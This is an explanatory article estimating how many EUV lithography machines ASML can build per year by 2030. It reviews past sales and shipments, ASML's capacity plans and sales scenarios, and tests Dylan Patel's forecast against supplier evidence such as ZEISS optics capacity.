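# How many EUV lithography machines can be made per year by 2030: the forecasts and their evidence

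## What an EUV machine does and what "machines per year" counts

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints circuit patterns on silicon using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Chipmakers use it for the finest parts of their most advanced chips, including the processors that train and run AI models and, increasingly, the memory beside them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines.

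ASML's annual output has therefore become an input to forecasts about AI. The number of EUV machines limits how many AI chips can be made, though electricity or buildings may run short first. A chapter heading in Dwarkesh Patel's *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview with Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, calls ASML "the #1 constraint for AI compute scaling by 2030". Whether that is right depends on how many machines a year ASML can build by 2030 and how many AI chips can be made with them. Published answers differ, partly because people disagree about what ASML's factories can produce and partly because they use "EUV machines per year" for different counts.

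### How a chip is printed

A chip begins as a small patch of a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across that carries many copies of the same design. The chipmaker builds the circuit up in layers. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 describes the cycle, which is much the same for each layer. The chipmaker deposits a thin film, such as a conductor or an insulator, on the wafer and coats it with resist, a substance that changes chemically where light strikes it. In the lithography machine, light falls on a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern at several times its final size, and the machine's optics shrink the pattern and project it onto the resist. The machine exposes one small field, shifts the wafer, and repeats this until it has covered the disc. An EUV pass is one such exposure of the whole wafer in an EUV machine.

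Baking and developing then fix the pattern and remove part of the resist. Reactive gases etch the film where the resist is gone, and for some layers the chipmaker also fires ions into the silicon to adjust its electrical properties. The chipmaker then strips the remaining resist and starts the next layer. Turning a wafer into finished chips involves hundreds of steps and can take six months. A leading-edge wafer needs about twenty or more EUV passes, and older, cheaper machines print the rest of its layers.

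In IO+'s *The limits of innovation* (2026), Maarten Voncken, a director in ASML's research organisation, judges a lithography machine by three measures: imaging (how small a structure it can print), overlay (how accurately one layer lines up with another) and throughput (how many wafers it handles per hour). Improving one tends to worsen another. Longer measurements make a machine more accurate but slower. Stronger motors and lasers make it faster, but their heat makes components expand, which can reduce accuracy. Raising throughput is the main alternative to building more machines, and it takes years of engineering.

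### Why the finest layers need EUV

How fine a pattern a machine can print follows from optics. The Rayleigh criterion, the standard formula, is

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest structure the machine can print, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how well the optics gather and focus light, and k1 is a factor that accounts for the rest of the optics and the process. For a single exposure, k1 cannot go below 0.25, so we can use 0.3 for illustration.

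The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machine uses 193-nanometre light and keeps a thin layer of water between lens and wafer, which raises its numerical aperture to 1.35. The formula gives about 43 nanometres for this machine. A standard EUV machine has a much smaller aperture, 0.33, but its wavelength is fourteen times shorter, so the formula gives about 12 nanometres.

Chipmakers can get below the DUV limit with multiple patterning, which splits one dense layer over two or more masks and exposes the wafer once for each. This adds masks, process steps and chances of misalignment, whereas an EUV machine can often print the same layer in one exposure. For many layers, EUV is therefore simpler and cheaper, but chipmakers short of EUV machines could still use the more expensive multiple patterning. DUV machines still print most layers in microchips.

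An EUV machine makes its light by firing lasers at molten tin (Jacobs, *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year*). Glass and air both absorb EUV light, so the machine uses mirrors in a vacuum. Each machine takes months to assemble from parts made by a large network of suppliers, and a single missing part can stall final assembly.

Two kinds of chips justify this expense, logic and DRAM. Logic chips are processors, and their makers use EUV in the most advanced generations. Makers of DRAM, the working memory that feeds data to a processor, adopted EUV later, but ASML reports a marked rise in adoption during 2025 as the cost per exposure fell. An AI chip combines a logic processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a form of DRAM. According to Futurum Group's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings*, ASML's management expects the number of EUV layers to rise further in DRAM and in two coming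 generations of logic, A14 and A10. Each added layer takes machine time, so the same number of machines would finish fewer wafers.

The main buyers are five companies. TSMC of Taiwan makes processors on contract for firms such as Nvidia. SK Hynix and Micron make memory chips, Samsung makes both logic and memory chips, and Intel makes mostly its own processors.

### Low-NA, High-NA and what they cost

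The standard machine, called low-NA, has a numerical aperture of 0.33. ASML sells it as the NXE, and the current version, the NXE:3800E, is specified to process 220 wafers an hour. The newer High-NA machine, sold as the EXE, has a numerical aperture of 0.55. With the same k1 as before, it prints structures of about 7 nanometres, so one exposure is enough for some layers that would need two or three on a low-NA machine.

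High-NA machines have contributed little to chip production so far, so the low-NA count matters more for the supply of AI chips over the next few years. ASML expects high-NA machines to start supporting high-volume manufacturing in 2027, and the four counted in its 2025 sales went to customers' research facilities. Intel bought the first machine of the version meant for mass production, and SK Hynix has installed another, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*. Jacobs reports that other chipmakers are delaying the purchase because of the cost and getting more out of their low-NA machines instead.

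A High-NA machine costs around €350 million and a standard one €170 million to €200 million, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. ASML's *Financial performance* for 2025 shows High-NA revenue €0.7 billion higher than the year before, on two more machines, which is consistent with that High-NA price.

heise online's range of €170 million to €200 million for a low-NA machine looks out of date. Tom's Hardware puts ASML's 2025 EUV revenue at €11.6 billion. Subtracting four High-NA machines at €350 million each leaves €10.2 billion for 44 low-NA machines, or about €232 million each. ASML's management said on its earnings call, in Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, that EUV revenue grew 39% in 2025, partly because it sold more machines and partly because the price was significantly higher, since most of the low-NA machines sold were the 3800 model. That growth rate implies an average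 of about €182 million for a low-NA machine in 2024, which is within heise online's range. The range was therefore probably right for the older mix of models, but a figure above €230 million is closer to what customers pay now. Even that may be low, because ASML booked a substantial part of its EUV revenue for the year as upgrades to machines already in the field.

These accounts give only an upper limit on the average price of a DUV immersion machine. ASML's machine sales in 2025 came to €24.5 billion, of which €12.9 billion was not EUV. If the 131 immersion machines that Tom's Hardware counts had brought in the whole €12.9 billion, they would have averaged €98 million each. The true average must be lower, because the €12.9 billion also includes simpler DUV machines and inspection equipment.

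### Capacity, shipments, recognised sales and installed base

Annual capacity is the number of machines ASML says it could build in a year. In July, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65 low-NA machines, a figure that excludes High-NA machines. Deliveries can fall short of capacity if customers order less or haven't finished the cleanrooms and power supply that the machines need. ASML described strong orders in July, so 2026 shipments should come close to 65, which makes the figure a usable reference point.

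Shipments are the machines that leave for customers in a year. They are the best measure of what the factories achieved, but ASML's annual accounts give more prominence to the number of machines on which it has recognised revenue, meaning it has recorded the sale in its books. A machine can ship in one year and be recorded as sold in the next, for instance when the customer has yet to test and accept it. Tom's Hardware counts at least eight High-NA machines with customers, while ASML recognised revenue on two in 2024 and four in 2025. Recognised sales are also unevenly spread within a year. Two of the four in 2025 fell in the last quarter, as ASML (2026) reported in January. Over several years shipments and recognised sales converge, but in any one year the difference can be mistaken for a rise or fall in output.

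Journalists often write "shipped" where ASML writes "recognized", and they often leave open whether a total includes High-NA. The recognised figures invite the mistake:

| Machines recognised in sales | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-NA | 42 | 44 |
| High-NA | 2 | 4 |
| All EUV | 44 | 48 |

ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025. Low-NA machines made up 42 of the 2024 total and 44 of the 2025 total, so comparing all EUV sales in 2024 with only low-NA sales in 2025 would wrongly show no growth. Jacobs gives ASML's planned output of EUV machines for 2026 as 36% above 2025 sales, but that percentage is correct only if 2025 sales include just the 44 low-NA machines. Compared with all 48, the increase would be 25%.

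Orders are also confusing because ASML reports them in euros. Its backlog, the value of orders it has accepted but not yet recorded as sales, was €38.8 billion at the end of 2025 and covers far more than EUV. New EUV orders in the last quarter of 2025 came to €7.4 billion, according to Futurum Group. At the average 2025 price, that would be about 30 machines, but the total doesn't show how many are low-NA or when ASML will deliver them.

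The installed base is every EUV machine in place at chipmakers, whatever year it arrived. About 95% of the lithography machines ASML sold in the past 30 years are still in use, and the first EUV machine for high-volume manufacturing shipped only in 2018, so the EUV base should be close to the sum of all past shipments. ASML's "Installed Base Management sales", €2.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, are revenue from service and upgrades, not the number of machines installed.

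Annual output adds to the installed base, the total number of machines in place, but the two can change at very different rates. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose chipmakers have 300 EUV machines in place, none retires, and ASML delivers either 60 or 120 a year.

| | Base if ASML delivers 60 a year | Base if ASML delivers 120 a year |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 300 | 300 |
| After one year | 360 | 420 |
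| After two years | 420 | 540 |
| After four years | 540 | 780 |

Doubling annual output makes the installed base only a sixth larger after one year and 44% larger after four. Chip output rises even later, because a machine delivered in December prints almost nothing that year. If deliveries are spread evenly over the first year, an average of 330 machines are at work in the slower case and 360 in the faster one, a difference of 9%. If ASML delivered no machines for a year, the 300 already installed would continue printing wafers as before.

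An estimate of how many AI chips the world could print in 2030 therefore has to start from the installed base, most of which would have arrived in earlier years. Annual output limits how fast that base can grow. An estimate of the world's supply based only on one year's new machines would be far too low, and doubling annual output would less than double the number of chips. AI forecasts need both numbers because the machines already in place also print chips for phones, personal computers and ordinary servers. Chipmakers can switch those machines to AI chips only by printing fewer of the others, but they can assign a new machine to AI as soon as it starts work.

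## Up to 2025: the plan for 90 machines a year and what was shipped

In November 2022 ASML planned to be able to build 90 low-NA EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026. In 2025 it sold 44. How to use ASML's current plans to forecast 2030 depends on the reason for the gap. If ASML couldn't build the machines, the forecast should be lower than its plans, but if customers didn't order them, the forecast depends mostly on demand.

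### Machines sold from 2018 to 2025

The table counts machines recognised in sales. A separate column gives shipments for the years in which ASML's full-year total is known.

| Year | Low-NA sold | High-NA sold | EUV machines shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | not known | 0 | 18 |
| 2019 | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| 2020 | 31 | 0 | not known |
| 2021 | about 40 (estimate) | 0 | not known |
| 2022 | 40 | 0 | 54 |
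| 2023 | 53 | 0 | not known |
| 2024 | 42 | 2 | not known |
| 2025 | 44 | 4 | not known |

ASML (2019) reported 18 shipments in 2018. *ASML Ramps Up EUV Scanners Production* (Shilov, 2020) gives 26 as both the number shipped and the number sold in 2019. ASML (2021) gives 31 for 2020, and the figures for 2023 and 2024 are from ASML's annual report for 2024. Percentages in press accounts of 2025 imply 43 or 44 low-NA machines, and ASML's annual report for 2025 gives 44, excluding High-NA machines.

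The 2021 figure is an estimate from revenue. EUV revenue in 2022 was €7 billion, 12% more than the year before, so 2021 revenue was about €6.25 billion. That would be 43 machines at the 2020 average price of about €145 million, or 36 at the 2022 average of €175 million.

In 2022 ASML shipped 54 EUV machines but recognised revenue on only 40, according to its call on that year's results (ASML, 2023). Customers wanted machines so urgently that ASML skipped part of the testing in its own factory and finished it at the customer's site. ASML calls this fast shipment, and it records the sale only once the customer accepts the machine. Fast shipments of all types of machine moved about €3.1 billion of revenue from 2022 into 2023, according to the press release on the results (ASML, 2023). The 14 EUV machines not recognised in 2022 would account for roughly €2.5 billion of that at the year's average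 price.

Some of the 53 machines sold in 2023 had therefore left the factory in 2022. If customers accepted all fourteen in 2023 and no other shipped machines were awaiting acceptance at the end of the year, ASML shipped only about 39 machines in 2023. In that case, shipments peaked in 2022, and sales peaked a year later only because of when ASML recorded them.

From 2019 to 2025, sales of all EUV machines grew at a compound rate of 10.8% a year, and sales of low-NA machines at 9.2%. Shipments tripled between 2018 and 2022, growing 32% a year, but then stopped growing. ASML sold 93 EUV machines in 2022 and 2023 together and 92 in 2024 and 2025 together.

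ASML had shipped its hundredth EUV machine by the end of 2020. Adding the next five years' sales gives an installed base of roughly 325 machines at the end of 2025, including early ones that were never meant for mass production.

### How ASML arrived at 90

In 2021 makers of cars, phones and computers couldn't get enough chips, and chipmakers rushed to add capacity. ASML's sales rose by a third that year, from €14.0 billion to €18.6 billion. ASML gave investors a long-term outlook in September 2021, but soon began looking for ways to raise production further because of new market information, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML hints at 60 billion euros in sales by 2030*. In its 2022 annual report, ASML said that demand was rising across its whole range and that supply-chain constraints made it harder to expand production.

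ASML (2022) then announced that it would raise annual capacity to 90 EUV and 600 DUV machines by 2025–2026, and to 20 High-NA machines by 2027–2028. The press release doesn't specify which EUV machines make up the 90. *Megatrends, wafer demand and capacity plans to support future growth*, a presentation by ASML's chief executive at the time (Wennink, 2022), gives the figure as 90 low-NA machines. The right comparison for 2025 is therefore the 44 low-NA machines, not the total of 48. A note on the slide describes ASML's figures as "capacity plans, not shipment plans".

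Wennink expected 90 machines a year to be about three times ASML's 2020 capacity. He also expected each machine to expose about 1.7 times as many wafers, so a year's output of machines would add five times as much wafer capacity as in 2020. ASML would need more than 65,000 square metres of extra production space and would have to invest about an additional €0.5 billion a year for five years. Its suppliers would invest about another €2 billion. The goal was fairly modest compared with past growth. Shipments had to grow 13.6% a year to rise from 54 in 2022 to 90 in 2026, less than half the growth rate of the previous four years.

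The demand forecast behind the plan rested on how many more wafers the world's chip factories would need to process. Wennink compared ASML's new model with the one from 2021:

| Added wafer capacity per year (thousand wafers a month) | 2021 model, 2020–2025 | 2022 model, 2020–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | 125 | 220 |
| Mature logic | 200 | 380 |
| DRAM | 80 | 80 |
| NAND (flash storage) | 100 | 100 |
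| Total | 505 | 780 |

Mature logic accounts for 180 of the extra 275, and chipmakers print those chips on DUV machines. The forecast for DRAM didn't change. Advanced logic provided the stronger case for EUV, but even that category included chips as old as 28-nanometre ones, which don't need EUV either. ASML expected advanced logic to grow because of a better outlook for servers, the arrival of virtual- and augmented-reality headsets, and larger chips that use less energy for the same work. ASML listed AI among the broad trends but didn't forecast the building boom that followed.

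Wennink then added another 150 for duplication. He expected about 10% of the world's capacity to be used inefficiently by 2030, because governments were subsidising domestic chip factories and contract chipmakers were competing for market share. As further evidence of demand, he cited more than $300 billion of investment announced by the three largest chipmakers.

### What SemiAnalysis doubted

Within days, SemiAnalysis doubted in *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* that ASML could ship so many machines and that customers would want them. Chip factories were already using less of their capacity, and SemiAnalysis expected this to get worse in early 2023. ASML argued that lithography machines were so scarce that a weak year would hardly affect it, but SemiAnalysis expected supply to catch up with demand during 2023, for EUV as well as older machines. It also thought ASML had counted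 chipmakers' investment plans carelessly, for example by presenting TSMC's $100 billion in Taiwan as a single item when it covered several sites over several years.

In *Lithography Intensity And Long-Term Wafer Demand*, Patel and Ahmad (2022) criticized the allowance for duplication. Chip factories run at an average of about 80% of capacity over the long term. Patel and Ahmad calculated that this average could fall to about 73% if a tenth of the world's capacity were surplus. On ASML's numbers, a fifth of the capacity added between 2025 and 2030 would be inefficient. Chipmakers might well decide not to build it, and the machines for it would then go unsold.

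SemiAnalysis also thought ASML's longer-term outlook was too optimistic about how much of chipmakers' equipment spending would go to lithography in the next generation of logic, and that it ignored 3D DRAM, a design that stacks memory cells on top of one another. This part of the argument has held up less well so far, because 3D DRAM had not displaced EUV by 2025 and DRAM makers were using more EUV than before.

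### Why sales stopped at half the target

Until 2022, the main limit on shipments was ASML's ability to build machines. At the start of 2018 ASML expected to ship 22 EUV machines that year, but it shipped 18 because of production problems late in the year and because some customers weren't ready. For 2019 it planned 30 and shipped 26. WikiChip Fuse's *ASML Q4* (2020) reports that the other four moved into early 2020 while the backlog grew. The fast shipments of 2022 are further evidence of a shortage, since ASML and its customers wouldn't have chosen to finish testing in the field if machines had been plentiful.

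By 2024, demand limited shipments. Sales of low-NA machines fell from 53 to 42, which ASML attributed to its logic customers. Competition among contract chipmakers had slowed some of them in bringing new generations into production, and they postponed several factories, which particularly affected the timing of EUV deliveries. ASML's sales to logic makers fell by €2.8 billion. Sales to memory makers rose by €2.6 billion, but those customers were mostly converting existing lines for high-bandwidth memory and newer DRAM, and added little capacity. New orders for all of ASML's products fell from €20.0 billion in 2023 to €18.9 billion in 2024, according to eeNews Europe's *ASMLs scores record revenues despite wafer fab push outs*.

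At least in these years, competition between contract chipmakers had the opposite effect to the one ASML's model assumed. In 2022 Wennink counted it as a reason for them to build more than they needed. Instead, one company pulled ahead and the others delayed their factories.

The AI boom didn't make up for this at first, because it benefited only a few of ASML's customers. ASML said that in early 2025 demand outside AI was still subdued, and the prospect of tariffs made some chipmakers hesitant to invest in large new plants. All three major DRAM makers reported gains from AI later in the year, but these came too late to change the 2025 count much, since each machine takes months to build.

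Sales of DUV machines support the view that demand was the main problem. ASML planned capacity for 600 a year but sold 396 in 2023, 374 in 2024 and 279 in 2025. It had been able to build at least 396 a year, so a lack of factory capacity doesn't explain the fall to 279. DUV sales in 2025 were 47% of the planned 600, similar to the 49% for low-NA EUV machines (44 of 90).

We can roughly divide the low-NA gap between weak demand and a lack of capacity. ASML shipped 54 machines in 2022 and put its capacity for 2026 at around 65, so it could probably have delivered between 54 and 65 in 2025. It sold 44, so weak demand left about 10 to 20 machines' worth of capacity unused. Reaching 90 would have required capacity for another 25 to 36 machines, which ASML didn't have. The lower bound of 54 is shaky, because it depended on moving some of the testing to customers and because ASML was building a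 simpler model at the time.

Weak demand probably also explains much of the missing capacity. Wennink had described the investment as phased, with room to slow down if the market turned, and ASML had little reason to prepare for 90 machines a year while selling 42. SemiAnalysis was therefore right to doubt demand for 2025, but its doubt about ASML's ability to build was never properly tested. Because ASML had held back, it could build only about 65 low-NA machines, not 90, when orders surged in 2026, the last year in the plan's window.

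High-NA machines are further behind their target, but the deadline is later. The price put chipmakers off, and ASML sold only four in 2025. Reaching the target of 20 a year by 2027–2028 would take a fivefold increase in two or three years.

### The 2030 sales range

At the same investor meeting in 2022, ASML forecast sales of €30 billion to €40 billion in 2025 and €44 billion to €60 billion in 2030. Sales in 2025 were €32.7 billion, within the range, even though ASML sold only half as many low-NA machines as it had planned capacity for. Higher prices per machine, revenue from service and upgrades, and strong DUV sales in China all helped. A sales forecast can therefore be accurate even when ASML sells far fewer machines than it planned for.

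ASML kept the 2030 range unchanged in November 2024 and divided it into three scenarios. The breakdown lists EUV sales separately from service and upgrades, so we can convert those sales into a number of machines. The conversion below uses the average 2025 price of about €232 million for a low-NA machine and €350 million for a High-NA machine.

| 2030 scenario | Total sales | EUV sales | Low-NA machines if no High-NA are sold | Low-NA machines if 20 High-NA are sold |
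|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | €44 billion | €22 billion | 95 | 65 |
| Moderate | €52 billion | €26 billion | 112 | 82 |
| High | €60 billion | €32 billion | 138 | 108 |

If ASML also sells 20 High-NA machines a year, the range in its sales scenarios for 2030 corresponds to 65 to 108 low-NA machines a year. New models will probably cost more, which would lower these numbers. The capacity goal of 90 is near the middle of that range, so ASML didn't need to go much beyond its 2022 plan to meet these scenarios.

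ASML began 2026 expecting sales of €34 billion to €39 billion for the year, and later raised this to €44 billion to €45 billion, which is already the level of the low scenario for 2030. This doesn't mean EUV output has reached the 2030 level. At the 2025 price, 65 low-NA machines would bring in about €15 billion, well short of the €22 billion in the low scenario, so DUV machines and service must account for much of the rise.

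### How far past forecasts missed

| Forecast | When ASML made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 22 EUV machines in 2018 | January 2018 | 18 shipped |
| 30 EUV machines in 2019 | January 2019 | 26 shipped |
| About 35 EUV machines in 2020 | January 2020 | 31 sold |
| Up to 50 EUV machines in 2021 | January 2020 | About 40 sold |
| Sales of €24–30 billion in 2025 | September 2021 | €32.7 billion |
| Capacity for 90 low-NA machines by 2025–2026 | November 2022 | 44 sold in 2025; capacity around 65 in 2026 |
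| Sales of €34–39 billion in 2026 | January 2026 | €44–45 billion now expected |

ASML's forecasts have been both too high and too low. From 2018 to 2021, when customers were generally waiting for machines, ASML fell 11% to 20% short of plans it had made one or two years earlier. Its 2022 plan looked three to four years ahead, and sales were half the planned capacity because demand became the limit before capacity did. The forecasts that proved too low were mostly in euros, but ASML's capacity figure for 2026 also rose during the year, from at least 60 low-NA machines to around 65.

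A capacity target alone is therefore a poor forecast of output. It is a reasonable estimate of what ASML could build if customers order early enough and keep ordering, though production problems might reduce that by perhaps a tenth or a fifth. The 2022 plan failed because ASML did not get enough orders in time. In 2026 ASML had more orders than it could fill quickly, so a forecast for 2030 made that year depends much more on how fast ASML and its suppliers can expand than on orders. Sales since 2022 provide little evidence of how fast that could be.

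## March 2026: the forecast of little more than 100 machines a year by 2030

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis gave the most widely discussed forecast of ASML's output on the Dwarkesh Podcast on 13 March 2026. He said ASML could make about 70 EUV machines a year at the time and would reach 80 in 2027. By the end of the decade he expected a little over 100 a year, "even under very aggressive supply chain expansion". He therefore expected ASML to become the binding constraint on AI chip production by 2028 or 2029. Counting machines already in place, he estimated a total of about 700 by 2030, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year.

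Patel didn't specify whether his figures of 70 machines in 2026 and 80 in 2027 included High-NA machines. ITdaily's *ASML aims to produce 60 EUV machines in 2026* (2026) gives ASML's plan a month later as 60 in 2026 and 80 in 2027. ASML's July capacity of around 65 low-NA machines, plus a few High-NA ones, comes to about 70. Patel's forecast therefore makes most sense as a count of all EUV machines, though he may have been rounding.

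If "a little over 100" means 105, Patel expected growth of about 9.5% a year between 2027 and 2030. Sales of all EUV machines grew 10.8% a year from 2019 to 2025, even though weak demand held them back at times. The forecast is therefore cautious in percentage terms, but less so in absolute terms, because ASML would have to add about eight machines to its annual output every year, close to the nine a year it added between 2018 and 2022.

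### Other estimates published before April 2026

ASML's 2022 plan is the closest thing to an earlier forecast that counts machines. Its low-NA and High-NA targets add up to 110 a year. If Patel was counting all EUV machines, he expected ASML to get near that total about two years late. His firm, SemiAnalysis, had doubted both the supply and the demand in that plan. By 2026 Patel still thought ASML would struggle to exceed roughly that total, but he now expected customers to want far more.

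ASML gives its 2030 outlook in sales, so converting it into machines requires a price. Patel's estimate of $300 million to $400 million per EUV machine is high, since the average low-NA machine sold in 2025 cost about $264 million at July 2026 exchange rates. The table converts ASML's scenarios both at 2025 prices and at the middle of Patel's range.

| Estimate | Published | Machines a year | What it counts |
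|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's capacity plan | November 2022 | 110 by 2027–2028 | 90 low-NA and 20 High-NA |
| ASML's sales scenarios at 2025 prices | November 2024 | 85–128 in 2030 | All EUV, including 20 High-NA |
| ASML's sales scenarios at $350 million a machine | November 2024 | 72–104 in 2030 | All EUV |
| Patel's forecast | March 2026 | A little over 100 by 2030 | Probably all EUV |

Patel's number is near the middle of ASML's range at 2025 prices and at the top of the range at his own price. His forecast seemed low compared with AI companies' plans, but not compared with what ASML was telling investors.

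Other writers described a shortage without forecasting output in 2030. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* makes a related argument about how long it takes to build data centres and chip factories, and estimates that a major upgrade of an existing chip factory takes about two years. Semiconductor Engineering said that ASML was struggling to keep up with orders and that its newest machines were allocated years in advance. This account was probably premature, since ASML still had unused capacity in 2025.

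### Patel's argument

Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, asked what would stop ASML from doubling or tripling its investment. Patel's answer rests on four premises:

1. An EUV machine has four main modules (the light source, the reticle stage, the wafer stage and the optics), and each has a complex supply chain of its own.
2. The suppliers depend on small numbers of very specialised people, whom they can't train quickly.
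3. When suppliers do expand, it takes a long time before they produce more.
4. Most suppliers don't believe the AI companies' forecasts of demand, so each company in the chain plans for less than its customer wants.

Complexity, training and delay would limit output even if everyone agreed on demand, whereas suppliers' disbelief in that demand limits output only until they change their minds. Patel treats these limits together, which is reasonable for 2027 but causes problems for a forecast of 2030.

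### The four modules

**The light source** fires 60,000 droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum. A laser hits each droplet twice, as ZEISS's *The light behind the digital age* explains. The first pulse makes the droplet expand, and the second heats it to around 220,000°C, so that it gives off EUV light. Patel names Cymer, ASML's subsidiary in San Diego, as the maker. ASML's *San Diego at a glance* confirms that the company develops light sources there. ASML says more than 400 people at the site make refill modules for EUV sources and complete DUV sources. The laser comes from the German company TRUMPF, so ASML can't expand production of the whole module by itself.

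**The reticle stage** holds the mask, or reticle, and moves it while the machine scans the pattern onto one small field of the wafer. ASML builds it in Connecticut, where it employs more than 1,300 people in manufacturing. Workers there combine the stage with the mask-loading mechanism to make what ASML calls the top module, which they ship to the headquarters in Veldhoven in the Netherlands.

**The wafer stage** carries the wafer in the opposite direction during the scan. Patel says only that it comes from Europe. PolicyRisk's *ASML Holding* lists wafer clamps, wafer tables and the parts that hold the mask among the products of ASML's Berlin site. ASML finished a 13,000-square-metre expansion there in November 2024.

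Both stages are hard to make because they must be so accurate. Patel says two layers of a chip can be misaligned by at most about 3 nanometres. Errors from different parts of the machine add up, so each moving part has to be accurate to less than a nanometre. But he gives no figure for how many stages or light sources the factories can produce, so the difficulty of building them doesn't establish that they would limit ASML to 100 machines a year.

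**The optics** are a better candidate for the limit. ZEISS SMT, the semiconductor division of the German company ZEISS, makes all of them. A collector mirror gathers the light from the source, an illumination system of about 15,000 parts shapes it and directs it onto the mask, and projection optics of about 20,000 parts focus the pattern onto the wafer. Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026) reports that only two places, Oberkochen and Wetzlar, can build these optics. ASML writes in its annual report for 2025 that ZEISS SMT's capacity limits the number of lithography machines ASML can produce. This strongly supports Patel, although the statement also covers DUV machines, and ASML said later in 2026 that its own assembly was the tighter limit.

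ASML then assembles the modules and tests the complete machine. Workers take it apart, ship it and rebuild it at the customer's factory, where they repeat the tests. Patel says this takes many months.

### Checking the details

Patel was speaking from memory, and several details differ from what manufacturers and the trade press have published.

| Detail | Patel | Published figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
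| Laser pulses per tin droplet | 3 | 2 | ZEISS |
| Site that makes the reticle stage | Wilmington, Connecticut | Wilton, Connecticut | ASML |
| Mirror coating | Molybdenum and ruthenium | Molybdenum and silicon | ZEISS |
| Mirrors per machine | About 18 | 6 | Semiconductor Engineering |
| Suppliers | More than 10,000, including indirect ones | 5,100 | ASML |

Patel's pulse count may be right if he was describing the more powerful light source that ASML demonstrated in February 2026. Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output by 50%* (2026) gives the increase as 600 to 1,000 watts, while Patel said 500 to 1,000. Both supplier counts can also be right, since ASML's figure probably leaves out its suppliers' own suppliers.

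Patel also gave the same acceleration for both stages, nine times that of gravity, which is unlikely. The optics shrink the pattern fourfold, so the mask has to move four times as fast as the wafer and needs much stronger acceleration.

The number of mirrors matters more, because Patel uses it to argue that ZEISS works more like a craft workshop than a mass producer. Each mirror reflects at most 70% of the light that hits it, so six in a row would pass at most about 12% of the light, and 18 would pass less than 0.2%. The illumination system and the collector also need mirrors, so the count of six probably covers only the projection optics, and the real total would be higher. But 18 in a single light path seems too many. For 60 machines a year, ZEISS would need 360 mirrors on the lower count and 1,080 on Patel's. Both numbers are very small for a factory product, so either count supports his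 argument.

### How much of the limit is physical

ASML's annual report supports Patel's point about training. Engineers with the right expertise are scarce and usually can't be hired from other industries, and new employees take longer to learn the work as the machines become more complex. ASML's suppliers have the same problem. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at ZEISS work on EUV optics. ZEISS's semiconductor division had about 7,500 employees in 2022, but they worked on all its products, so his guess could be right.

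But expansion may not require many new people. When ZEISS began building a factory for lithography optics in Wetzlar, with more than 12,000 square metres of space, it expected to create 150 jobs there in production and development (ZEISS, 2023). Training 150 specialists would be difficult in a single year but seems quite feasible between 2023 and 2030.

The mirrors are slow to make. In 2022 Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that a lens takes more than 12 months, according to *ASML is the Next Bottle Neck in Chip Manufacturing*. High-NA mirrors, which are much larger than low-NA ones, also take ZEISS about a year. But the time needed to make each mirror doesn't determine how many ZEISS can finish in a year. With twice as many polishing machines, measuring chambers and trained staff, ZEISS could work on twice as many mirrors at once, though the first extra ones would still take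 about a year to finish.

By the time Patel spoke, output in 2026 was almost fixed, and there was little room to change output in 2027. Suppose ZEISS had spare space, equipment and staff in March 2026 and immediately started extra sets of mirrors. The mirrors would take about 12 months, and ASML's assembly and testing took about 22 weeks, so the first extra machine would ship around August 2027. In practice it would ship later, because ZEISS would first have to buy equipment and train people.

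New buildings take longer. ZEISS broke ground on an expansion of its Oberkochen site in May 2022, and staff moved into the first new building, which contains offices, in July 2026 (ZEISS, 2026). The other buildings will open in stages. At the same pace, a site begun in March 2026 would open its first building in 2030, too late to add much to that year's output.

This supports Patel's claim that expansion is slow but contradicts his claim that ZEISS and the other suppliers "have not tried to expand". The work at Oberkochen and Wetzlar had been under way for three or four years when he said this. ASML was helping to pay for ZEISS's expansion. Tom's Hardware reports that at the end of 2025 ZEISS SMT owed ASML €1.91 billion in loans and had received another €1.19 billion in advance payments for optics. ASML's purchases from ZEISS SMT rose from €3.33 billion in 2023 to €4.41 billion in 2025, although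 ASML sold fewer machines. Expensive High-NA optics probably account for some of that increase.

So the four-year wait for buildings began in 2022, well before the interview. It's unclear how much these sites will add to the output of low-NA optics, because part of the space is for High-NA and other products, and neither company has published a figure in sets of optics per year. Without that figure, it's hard to derive a ceiling of about 100 machines a year from ZEISS's capacity.

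History also gives some reason to doubt that a shortage of optics means slow growth. *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that ZEISS was the bottleneck in EUV production in the late 2010s and again during the pandemic. ASML still tripled its shipments between 2018 and 2022, so ZEISS was able to expand quickly while it was the bottleneck. Growth at that rate would be much harder now, because ASML started from only 18 machines in 2018.

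Testing is the easiest of the physical limits to change. ASML had already moved some final tests to customers' factories when machines were scarce. By July 2026 it planned to cut its cycle time from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16, partly by testing less, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*.

### Why suppliers plan for too little

In the chain of disbelief Patel describes, AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic know they need some amount X. Nvidia is less convinced and builds X − 1, and the companies further up the chain subtract a little more or even halve the number.

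Small cuts compound along the supply chain, which runs from AI companies to Nvidia, TSMC, ASML, ZEISS and ZEISS's suppliers. If each of the five links after the AI companies plans for 10% less than its customer wants, ZEISS's suppliers prepare for only 59% of the original demand. A machine needs every part, so the most cautious supplier of an essential part can limit production for everyone else.

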